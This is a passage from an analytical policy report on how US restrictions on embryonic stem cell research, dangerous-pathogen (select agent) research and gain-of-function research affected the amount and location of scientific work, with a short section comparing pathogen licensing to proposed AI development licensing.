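If the policy did cause a loss, it should be largest in derivation, the making of new cell lines, because federal money could pay for experiments on approved lines but never for making new ones. Moon and Cho therefore used keywords to sort 993 papers into three subfields: derivation, differentiation (cells turning into other types) and medical use. They asked three stem cell researchers at Korea's National Institute of Health whether the categories were sensible. A paper could belong to more than one subfield. Differentiation accounted for 62% of the papers and derivation for less than 10%.

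| US share (number of US papers) | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All embryonic stem cell research | 22% (14) | 30% (108) | 31% (301) |
| Derivation | 25% (2) | 14% (5) | 27% (30) |
| Differentiation | 25% (7) | 32% (86) | 33% (178) |

The American share of work on derivation fell after the announcement, while the American share rose for differentiation and for medical uses, where it went from 25% to 33%. This is what one would expect if the policy discouraged only the work it targeted.

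The numbers are very small, though. The 25% share before the drop to 14% represents only two papers, so it is more useful to compare derivation with other embryonic stem cell research in 2002–2005. Moon and Cho counted a paper once for each country involved, and Americans had 5 of the 36 country entries for derivation. They would have had about 11 if their share had matched their 30% share of the whole field. Moon and Cho calculate a 2% probability that chance alone would produce so low a count, but the shortfall is still only about six papers.

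American research on deriving new stem cell lines also depended heavily on foreign colleagues. Of the 37 American papers on derivation from 1998 to 2008, 26 (70%) had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% for differentiation and 23% for RNA interference. From 2002 to 2005, American scientists published only one derivation paper without foreign help. Germany, which prohibited its scientists from making new lines, also took part in derivation research through international partnerships.

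Some of this was probably displacement, but the co-author lists don't show who did which experiment or whether Americans began collaborating because of the 2001 policy. Both American derivation papers from before 2002 were international collaborations, and American scientists had no federal money for the work then either.

Moon and Cho argue that American derivation researchers deliberately chose partners in more permissive countries. They scored national policies from 1 (permissive) to 4 (prohibitive), gave the United States a 2, and averaged the scores of all countries on each paper. The mean was 1.80 for derivation, 1.88 for differentiation and 1.93 for RNA interference. These averages appear to include papers by Americans alone, which automatically score 2. Without those papers, the mean works out to about 1.7 in all three fields. Derivation researchers worked with foreigners more often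 than Americans in the other two fields did, but partners in all three fields came from about equally permissive countries.

By 2006–2008 the American share of papers on deriving stem cell lines had recovered to 27%. Two-thirds of those papers still had foreign co-authors, but ten had none, up from one in the previous period.

### State money in place of federal money

Moon and Cho attribute the recovery partly to new funding from states and private donors. The largest programme was in California, where voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research in 2004 through Proposition 71. According to Vakili and colleagues, American states provided $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007. That was nearly three times what NIH spent on it in 2008.

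Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding stem cell research in 2005 or 2006 (California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey) with two that began in 2007 or 2008 (Maryland and New York) and with the remaining states. Publications followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007. The number of publications then rose quickly in the states that had funded early and fell in those that never did. Maryland and New York fell behind at first but recovered once their own programmes started. California eventually accounted for 30% of American publications and Massachusetts for 12%.

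State money mainly replaced federal money, which let American scientists continue their work in the United States. It may also have drawn work from other states, which would help explain why output fell in states without a programme. Some of the gap between funded and unfunded states may have opened anyway, because states with strong stem cell laboratories had more reason to fund them. The funded states pulled ahead about three years after the national recovery began, so state money cannot explain how the recovery started.

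California set up the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine partly so that scientists could use cell lines that NIH would not support, but most of the embryonic stem cell studies it helped to fund used only lines that had been eligible for federal money under Bush. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* (Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues, 2013) examined 185 of these studies, published from 2008 to 2011, and found that 77% used only those lines. Among the 75 studies with no NIH money, the share was 67%.

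Schuldt and colleagues, who include Löser, think habit explains this better than policy does, because scientists prefer cells that are already in the freezer and that other groups have described in detail. They simulated a field in which each new study usually picks existing lines in proportion to how often earlier studies used them. A few early lines came to dominate, much as they had in reality, even though the simulation included no government policy. H9, one of the original Wisconsin lines, appears in 996 of the 2,338 studies they collected worldwide. Researchers in countries with opposite policies also favoured similar lines.

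This finding undermines the common claim that scientists kept using a few old lines because of Bush's cut-off date. The policy may still have contributed, as Schuldt and colleagues acknowledge. If federal money gave the approved lines an early advantage, the same imitation would have enlarged it. The finding also helps explain why a restriction that sounded severe could have a modest effect on total output, because most scientists wanted the old cells and the government was willing to fund work on them.

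### Switching to other kinds of cell

A scientist who wanted to keep a federal grant could also switch to adult or animal stem cells. The switch counts as substitution if the policy barred federal money for the original project, and as chilling if the scientist gave up work on an approved line that NIH would have funded.

Publication counts do little to show how much work American scientists moved from human embryonic stem cells to other stem cells, because the second field was so much larger. Vakili and colleagues found 64,047 papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010, while American scientists published roughly 600 on human embryonic stem cells. Another 600 American papers on adult or animal cells would have raised the American share of that field by less than one percentage point.

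Reprogrammed adult cells later became a more important alternative, since making them doesn't destroy an embryo. *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012) suggests that scientists may have developed this technique so quickly partly because they wanted to escape the restrictions. It also points out that the technique relied on skills and protocols from embryonic stem cell research. A complete ban might therefore have given scientists more reason to find an alternative but made it harder to develop.

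### Chilling among scientists

The clearest survey evidence of a chilling effect comes from a later episode, not the 2001 policy. In August 2010 a federal judge blocked NIH from funding any embryonic stem cell research, after two scientists who worked on adult stem cells and several other plaintiffs sued. Funding resumed in September while the government appealed. That November, according to Georgia Tech's *US stem cell research harmed by uncertainty* (2011), Levine asked 370 American stem cell scientists how the continuing uncertainty was affecting their work.

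Fifty survey respondents (14%) said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 (9%) said they were shifting away from it, and 44 (12%) said funding uncertainty was impeding further research, according to California Healthline's *Survey: Funding Uncertainty Impeding Stem Cell Research*. Levine (2011), in *Policy Uncertainty and the Conduct of Stem Cell Research*, found that the uncertainty also harmed scientists who did not work with embryonic cells.

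Embryonic stem cell research was legal throughout, and by November NIH could fund it again, so scientists' decisions to delay or abandon the work were a chilling effect. The harm to scientists in other stem cell fields is an even clearer example, because the lawsuit did not threaten federal funding for their cells. But the survey recorded what respondents said about their plans, and many had a strong interest in secure funding. It also measured a reaction to the risk of losing all federal support, a more serious threat than Bush's policy, which still allowed funding for the approved lines.

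Owen-Smith and colleagues think that uncertainty may damage the field as much as restrictions do. They interviewed a young scientist who had used California's money to study nerve cells made from a Harvard stem cell line called HUES9. When Obama removed the cut-off date in 2009, she expected to continue with federal money. NIH then limited the line to diabetes research because the embryo donors had agreed only to that. She told her boss, "I'm not going to do that again with another line", and was considering leaving the field. The 2009 policy was meant to expand research, but it discouraged her because she could not predict how NIH would apply it.

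### Chilling among companies

Bush's policy placed no limits on private research, so it could reduce company projects only indirectly, by discouraging them. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, looked for this effect in cell therapy, the treatment of disease with living cells. In 2002, American companies moved 26 new therapies into development, compared with 5 by foreign companies. In 2005, American companies started 10 and foreign companies started 24, but American companies were ahead again by 2006.

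The published version of the study, *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019), covers 570 projects and also finds that American companies started fewer projects and abandoned more after the policy change. Huang and Jong's explanation is that a company commits money to a therapy years before it knows which scientific problems it will have to solve, and counts on universities to solve some of them. When public funding for that science looks uncertain, the company and its potential partners hold back.

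If this is right, the limits discouraged much more than embryonic cell research. In the 2014 version, 43% of the projects used the patient's own cells, which cannot be embryonic.

The timing makes it harder to attribute the drop to the policy, however. American companies still had a large lead in 2002, the policy's first full year, and lost it by 2005, when academic research was already recovering. Companies may respond more slowly than universities, since a therapy takes years to reach trials. The drop may also have had other causes, such as changes in the market for biotechnology investment. The growth in foreign projects could be displacement, but Huang and Jong do not show that any of those projects would otherwise have started in the United States.

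The evidence on failed projects is weaker. Of the therapies that companies began in 2001–2003, 48 of the 52 American ones (92%) and 23 of the 27 foreign ones (85%) failed, so two more foreign failures would have closed the gap. After adjusting for differences between the projects, Huang and Jong estimate failure rates of 94% and 82%. That difference is statistically significant, but it depends on the same 79 projects. Leiden University's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019) calls the American failure rate "much higher", which makes the result sound firmer than it is. It also says that American projects recovered after Obama lifted the restrictions in 2009, but in the 2014 data American companies had already regained their lead in 2006.

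## US security rules for dangerous pathogens after 2001

The US rules for dangerous pathogens apply to every laboratory, regardless of who funds its work, so American scientists cannot avoid them by finding private money, as they could with the 2001 stem cell limits. But the rules forbid very little, and a laboratory may study anthrax or Ebola once the government has approved its building, staff and safety plans. Congress tightened the rules after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, and at about the same time it greatly increased funding for research on these pathogens.

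### How the licence works

The rules cover "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins on a government list that includes the causes of anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. Congress ordered the first version in 1996, after a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations obtained plague bacteria from an American culture collection. That version governed only transfers, so laboratories did not have to register to keep a select agent they already had. The article *Pathogen Security* reports that they had to register before shipping or receiving one, and that Congress required the agents to stay available for legitimate research.

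Two further laws extended the rules to possession. NIH's *USA Patriot Act* explains that the 2001 act made it a crime to possess a pathogen or toxin of a type or in a quantity not justified by research or another peaceful purpose. The act also barred "restricted persons" from any access to select agents. This group includes non-resident foreigners from designated countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biosecurity After 2001*. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 added crop and livestock pathogens to the list of select agents, and required institutions and individuals to register before possessing, using or transferring any listed agent.

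*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how registration works. The institution names an official responsible for compliance, writes plans for security, safety and emergencies, and keeps an inventory. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. Government inspectors visit before the first registration, at each renewal every three years, and at least once in between, often unannounced.

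The rules come closest to a ban in requiring separate permission for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. From 2014 to 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests for experiments that might fall into these categories. Officials decided that 20 did, and refused 8.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, reported that 230 institutions and 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. It carried out 196 inspections that year and barred 18 people, but did not suspend or revoke any institution's registration.

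Penalties can be severe. Two violations of the rules on restricted experiments led to fines of between $40,000 and $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Experiments*. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that prosecutors charged a graduate student with unjustified possession of a select agent for keeping frozen tissue containing anthrax. The student had been told to clear out old specimens and took this as permission to save the useful ones. Supervisors told investigators that keeping such samples was ordinary practice.

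### Anthrax and Ebola papers before and after the laws

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman, 2010) is the main study measuring how the laws affected research. It compares papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as the control. *Klebsiella* is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not on the list of regulated pathogens.

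The number of papers published each year on the two listed pathogens rose after 2002, as did the number of authors and the rate at which new authors entered the field. More institutions took part, and they collaborated more. The work did not concentrate in a few "gatekeeper" institutions with the money to comply with the rules, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to.

They found two signs of harm. Authors in the select agent field came and went faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. This could mean that the rules were driving people out, or that the new money attracted scientists who did one project and left.

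The larger effect was on output per dollar. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the figures.

| Papers per $1 million of US funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

Dias and colleagues concluded that the cost of select agent research had risen two- to fivefold. That range roughly matches the raw figures for Ebola and anthrax, which don't account for the decline in the control group, *Klebsiella*. If papers per million dollars had fallen by the same 35% for both as for *Klebsiella*, anthrax research would have produced about 11 and Ebola research about 9. Compared with those figures, the actual cost per paper was about 3.7 times as high for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

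The Ebola result also depends on whether the decline is measured in absolute or proportional terms. Output fell by nine papers per million dollars for *Klebsiella*, the control, and by eight for Ebola, so Ebola research did slightly better in absolute terms. The anthrax result holds on both measures.

### What the new money did to the ratio

The bigger problem is that funding for research on the listed pathogens rose sharply just as the laws took effect. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reports that Congress authorised $1.5 to $1.75 billion for bioterrorism research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in the 2003 budget year, roughly six times the $270 million of the year before.

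When funding rises that much, the number of papers rarely rises as fast. New laboratories take years to build and staff, and some of the money goes to developing vaccines and drugs, which yields few papers per dollar. If a pathogen's funding rises sixfold and its papers double, papers per dollar fall by two-thirds, even if no law has changed. The control group can't correct for this, because *Klebsiella* was not a biodefence priority and probably had no comparable increase in funding.

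Dias and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match funding to particular papers, but CIDRAP quotes them as writing that their figures "clearly indicate that the efficiency of select agent research fell sharply". The figures show that each dollar bought fewer papers, but not how much of the fall came from the laws.

The rules probably slowed some research. Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a report for The Scientist, that some researchers said their projects took twice as long because of the paperwork. Scientists had to record the exact volume of a sample even when moving it between containers in the same laboratory, and they spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said she waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer waited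 six to nine months just to enter the level below it for training. The Army adds its own rules to the federal ones, so Hensley's experience may be worse than a university scientist's.

According to a review by Morse that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, about 40% of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 had used research funds for security upgrades. Over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate.

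### Joint work with foreign scientists

Casman also told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration between American and foreign authors. In the study, however, joint papers on Ebola increased, and joint papers on anthrax declined only in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria.

That pattern is odd because the licence largely doesn't cover such research. If the rules themselves were the obstacle, joint work with the dangerous strains should have suffered most. There may have been a chilling effect, with American scientists or their foreign partners avoiding any research that mentioned anthrax. Or the new money may have favoured work on virulent strains and drawn partnerships towards it. Publication counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

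Other countries also tightened their rules after the anthrax letters, which made moving abroad less attractive. France, Canada and Singapore adopted very strict rules, according to *Bacillus anthracis, "la maladie du charbon", Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*. Hensley thought these foreign laws made partners hesitant to share samples. Her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from a German research institute, which had received the body of an American soldier who died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Afghanistan.

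### Institutions and researchers that left

The government tightened the rules again in 2012. It placed 11 pathogens, including anthrax and Ebola, in a new top tier with stricter security, and added the SARS coronavirus to the main list. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed scientists, safety officers, companies and public laboratories about what they had lost because of the rules. The interviews, with a limited number of people, show how the rules can push someone out of the field but not how often this happens.

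Several institutions told Berger and colleagues that they had given up select agents because of the cost of security and vetting. Official reports show that 27 institutions withdrew in 2015 and 16 in 2016, leaving 276. Some had transferred the work to another registered laboratory or changed their interests, so not every withdrawal was a loss to research. The total had fallen to 230 by the end of 2024, but only three institutions withdrew that year, all because they no longer needed the agents.

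Many researchers who worked on the SARS coronavirus closed their programmes when it was added to the select agent list in 2012, and moved to pathogens that were not on the list. One of them had worked with select agents before and switched mainly to avoid the administrative work. Seven years later, a related coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic, so the loss of this research may have been harmful, though nobody has estimated what the programmes would have found.

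The highest rates of withdrawal followed a separate 2014 federal policy, which requires universities to review federally funded research that others could misuse. It covers botulinum toxin even in amounts too small to need a select agent licence. At two universities, 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 investigators who used such small amounts stopped because of the policy. Many had used the toxin only as a laboratory tool, and they found a substitute or changed their experiments. Safety staff speculated that these scientists gave up the toxin so readily because they were less used to biosecurity rules than select agent researchers.

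Unclear rules made matters worse, as they had for stem cells. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its laboratories had sent out anthrax samples that might still be alive. A 2017 rule therefore required laboratories to prove that their methods for killing a pathogen worked, but it did not specify how much proof was enough. University committees set extremely strict standards or refused to approve any methods, and nearly a year later several virus laboratories still had no approved method. Testing cost from about $100,000 to several million dollars, paid from research budgets.

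Some of the lost work helped protect against disease. Veterinary laboratories that might come across a select agent in a sick animal can test for it without a licence, but they must report what they find within seven days. Some stopped offering these tests for fear of being penalised for paperwork mistakes, and the loss of testing could delay the detection of an outbreak. Vaccine research suffered too. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) records complaints that the rules were preventing research on vaccines against *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infects cattle and bison. The Department of Agriculture agreed that the rules were a burden and removed three *Brucella* species from the list in January 2025. It had first asked for comments on the idea in March 2020, although the law requires a review of the list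 every two years.

In these interviews, most of the work that moved stayed in the United States. Drug companies closed their own select agent laboratories and hired specialist contractors, who passed compliance costs on to the government through their fees. This may have made the work safer, since the contractors do it all the time. Berger and colleagues warn that trained scientists "may" take their skills to foreign institutions, but don't describe anyone who did.

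### What the licence and the money did together

Research on the listed pathogens expanded under the licence, but each paper cost more and small or occasional users found it harder to take part. Nobody has estimated what share of the research moved abroad. A large share seems unlikely, because American output grew and several other countries have strict rules too, but individual projects could still have moved.

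The growth makes it harder to say whether the policy lowered total risk. A licence can reduce danger without stopping any work, by making each experiment safer. But the money also put more people in contact with dangerous pathogens. Eleven federally supported research centres involved nearly 500 lead scientists at almost 300 institutions, most of them new to biodefence, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Not all of them handled select agents. If the amount of dangerous work doubled, the rules would have to halve the risk of each experiment to keep total risk the same. Having more insiders is also a risk in itself. The FBI concluded that a scientist with 30 years' experience at an Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

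The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003, select agent work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made nobody in the general public ill. Accidents that cause such harm are rare enough that this good record can't show how many the rules prevented.

### The proposal to license AI in the same way

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the select agent system is a good precedent for licensing AI development. Most licences apply when a company sells or uses a product, but this system covers research, because handling the pathogens is itself dangerous. They see a similar risk in AI development, where someone could steal a dangerous model before its release and a system might even cause harm during training. They would require a licence only for high-risk work, as the pathogen rules do.

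Their main evidence that the licence works is that the government suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. They also interviewed three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of the two agencies that run the programme, and all three considered registration effective. This evidence is fairly weak, because the sanctions show that inspectors found serious violations but not that they prevented accidents, and former officials are hardly neutral judges of their own agency's programme.

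Anderson-Samways and Acharya are more critical of the list. It covers pathogens already known to be dangerous and largely misses new ones that scientists could engineer, which they consider the greatest threat. They prefer Canada's approach, which keeps a list but also requires laboratories to assess the risks of planned research, including work on modified pathogens. They argue that AI would need something similar because nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability a new model might have.

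Assessing each project individually is difficult because its risks can be hard to predict. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that scientists could not predict how dangerous an organism would be from its genetic sequence with enough certainty for regulation, and might not be able to for decades. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect the same problem in predicting an AI model's capabilities. They suggest combining fixed checklists with case-by-case assessment, and slowing or pausing development where there is too little evidence to judge the risk. They also doubt that governments could hire enough AI experts as inspectors, although the pathogen programme has recruited many people with doctorates in microbiology.

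Anderson-Samways and Acharya find it plausible that the rules hinder biodefence research but call the evidence limited and mixed. A senior official they interviewed at a high-security laboratory had a researcher facing a year's wait for approval. They also suggest investing more in AI safety where regulators can't assess the risks reliably. The pathogen case gives a stronger reason to pair a licence with funding, since scientists put up with the paperwork when funding had grown about sixfold. A government that copied the licence without the funding should expect to lose more safety research than the American publication figures suggest.

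## US limits on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

The US limits on gain-of-function research are conditions on federal funding, like the 2001 stem cell policy. Laboratories that hold listed pathogens also need a select agent licence. Displacement matters more here than it did for stem cells, because a pandemic virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can reach the United States within days, so a rule that only moves the experiments abroad does little to protect Americans. There is also much less evidence than for stem cells, mostly grant counts, one map of the field and a few disputed cases.

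### The bird flu papers and the scientists' own pause

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study human flu because ferrets and humans have similar respiratory systems, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

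The US officials who had funded the work considered it vital for pandemic planning. Some scientists feared that someone might use the published details to make a weapon. In early 2012 the government called the virologist Michael Imperiale to a conference room near Washington to read drafts of the two papers. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), a foreign government had judged one draft too risky to post or email. Journals published both papers later that year.

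In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. It lasted about a year. The pause was unlikely to push the work abroad, because the researchers who signed worked in several countries and included those best able to do the experiments. But they could also end it whenever they chose. When they did so in January 2013, they advised laboratories in the United States, and foreign laboratories with American funding, to wait until the US government had finished writing its rules. For a short time, flu researchers therefore considered the work acceptable if it had European funding rather than American.

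### The funding pause of October 2014

The argument in 2012 was mainly about misuse. Accidents became a larger concern after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and other pathogens in 2014. The ethical study *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that a newly created pathogen can be a serious safety risk even if nobody tries to misuse it, and that the risk of accidents may be easier to measure than that of misuse.

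In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for experiments expected to make certain viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The administration also asked laboratories with other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

The pause also stopped research that few people had meant to stop. MERS was a new disease in 2012, and scientists needed an animal to test drugs and vaccines in. Ordinary mice don't catch it, so researchers were adapting the virus to grow in mice. The wording of the pause covered this work because an adapted virus causes more disease in a mammal than the original did. But adapting a virus to mice doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous to people.

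NIH counted 21 projects affected by the pause. It later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, so that they could go ahead.

During the pause, a federal advisory board studied the risks and benefits. In 2016 it recommended extra review only for the small group of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of such proposals by the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department.

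NIH referred only four projects for that review from 2018 to July 2025, according to GAO. The researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. The rule may have affected more projects than these, because NIH also let applicants avoid review by removing the risky part of a proposal, and nobody has published how many did so. The low number could equally mean that NIH referred too few projects, as critics of the system argued.

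### What the pause did to research

There appears to be no controlled estimate of how the pause affected the amount or location of research. The best description of the field is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a 2023 study by Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They trained a machine-learning classifier to find papers in which scientists had made a pathogen more or less able to cause disease. It found about 7,000 published between 2000 and mid-2022. Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53% of them and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%, with joint papers counted for both countries.

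These figures can't show the effect of the 2014 pause. They include all pathogens, not just the three the pause covered, and they give each country a single share for the whole period. They also include loss-of-function research, in which scientists weaken a pathogen, often to make a vaccine. Papers on weakening a pathogen were nearly twice as common as papers on strengthening one. The classifier was also imprecise. When experts checked a sample of the papers it flagged, only about 58% were relevant.

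The map shows that restricted work could move abroad. About 21% of the papers used serial passage, in which researchers infect one animal or cell culture after another and let the pathogen evolve. This needs only basic laboratory equipment. Two-thirds of the papers involved more than one institution, and Americans' most common foreign partners were Chinese institutions. An American team that lost its funding would often have had a foreign colleague who could continue the work.

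Schuerger and colleagues also surveyed researchers about gain-of-function rules, but only 14 responded, a rate of 4%. Several complained of vague definitions and poorly informed regulators. The CSET team suspects that scientists avoid defending this research in public for fear of losing funding, which would limit what they say rather than the experiments they run.

A study of the pause would need to follow three groups of experiments from several years before 2014 until a few years after 2017. The affected group would be experiments that strengthen influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. One control group would be experiments that weaken the same viruses, to account for the surge of interest in coronaviruses after MERS appeared. The other would be experiments that strengthen viruses the pause did not cover, such as dengue, to account for changes in laboratory methods. Neither control is enough alone.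 Researchers can easily switch from strengthening a virus to weakening it, and 29% of the papers in the CSET map did both.

Whoever runs the study would also have to read each paper's methods to find out where the experiment took place. They could compare the 11 projects that stayed stopped with the 10 that NIH exempted, although NIH presumably chose the exempted projects because they were more useful or less dangerous. The "before" period would have to start earlier than 2012, because the scientists' own pause had already reduced work on H5N1 that year.

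Even a well-designed study might not detect research that moved abroad, because the pause stopped only 11 projects. Suppose each would have produced two relevant papers a year, or 66 in total over three years, and the pause prevented half of them. A study would probably detect the loss of 33 papers. But if the leakage share was 0.3, only about 10 would have reappeared abroad, spread over several countries and years, and ordinary variation could easily hide them. The number of projects is real, but the publication rate, the share prevented and the leakage share are invented for illustration.

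### American money in Wuhan

People who believe that restrictions push dangerous research abroad often point to Wuhan. NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study coronaviruses in Chinese bats. EcoHealth passed part of the money, nearly $600,000 according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Shi Zhengli's laboratory there took the spike proteins that wild bat coronaviruses use to enter cells and attached them to the backbone of a different virus.

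The grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered the hybrid viruses, and NIH decided that it did not. NIH renewed the grant in 2019 and terminated it in April 2020, after President Donald Trump called for its cancellation. That July, NIH changed the termination to a suspension.

Critics say the United States paid for experiments in Wuhan that it had stopped at home. They note that some of the hybrid viruses later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice with some human genes. Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the grant, separately told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition of research covered by the pause. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue, reports both positions in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite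 concerns, emails show*.

Neither position makes this a case of displacement. If Daszak and Fauci are right, American laboratories could have done the same experiments with federal money, so the pause gave nobody a reason to move them abroad. If the critics are right, the pause also applied in Wuhan, because it was a condition on federal money wherever scientists spent it. NIH would then have failed to enforce the pause. The dates also count against displacement, and so does the purpose of the grant, because the bats it was meant to study were in China.

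The pause may still have led American scientists to leave more of the hybrid-virus work to their Chinese partners than they had planned, which would support a narrower version of the claim. Showing this would require emails or research plans from 2014 and 2015 in which the division of work changed. There is some evidence against this, because NIH let a similar American-led study, based at the University of North Carolina, continue during the pause, and it was published in 2015.

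Even proof that COVID-19 began with a leak in Wuhan would not show that the 2014 pause had sent this kind of research there. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no outbreak that had definitely come from such research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed thought the pandemic had come from it "beyond a reasonable doubt".

### The 2025 order and the suspended grants

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later NIH announced in a notice titled *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept applications for such research. In June NIH said it would end support for existing projects in countries of concern and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for projects everywhere else.

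The order used a list of seven experimental outcomes that had been in US policy since 2012, but it greatly changed the number of pathogens covered. The history below draws on *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, a review by Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), and on GAO's account of the 2014 pause.

| Period | What the rule covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2025 | 15 listed pathogens and toxins, seven outcomes | Extra review |
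| 2014–2017 | Strengthening influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Federal funding paused |
| 2017–2025 | Strengthening pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Departmental review before funding |
| Due to start in 2025, then withdrawn | More than 100 pathogens and toxins, nine outcomes | Extra review |
| Since 2025 | Any pathogen or toxin, seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal funding |

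Tuberculosis was not among the 15 pathogens, so most scientists who studied it had no experience of these rules. In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

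NIH flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the outcome that covers resistance to drugs and other treatments. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common methods to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. That resistance already exists in patients, and the researchers wanted to overcome it. The group has an interest in tuberculosis funding, but its description of the methods fits NIH's classification.

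NIH and its critics both say that NIH suspended studies its own specialists thought were outside the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had judged safe. In a statement relayed by OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that its staff were supposed to list every project that could "potentially" meet the definition but had removed the ones they considered harmless, and that Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

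The temporary pause was still holding up 40 projects in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Some of the others dealt with antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

There is no published evidence that any of these projects has moved abroad or found private funding. That could change, since a laboratory may take years to find a new funder. For tuberculosis, however, leakage matters less than the loss of the research. The disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so stopping these experiments removes little risk of a pandemic. But tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so a delay to new drugs could lead to many deaths. In the formula for net gain, r is small and S may be large, so the suspensions could do more harm than good even without any leakage.

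The suspensions may also discourage scientists whose grants NIH has not suspended. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostics. Godbold and colleagues think scientists are probably hesitating to propose important studies of how pathogens spread and cause disease, though nobody has counted the proposals that scientists decided not to send.

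### The 2026 policy

The permanent rule arrived in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research on any pathogen or toxin that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes:

- making it more harmful
- weakening the body's immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
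- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct pathogen

The "more harmful" category includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that living things use. Some scientists fear that such microbes could threaten all other life.

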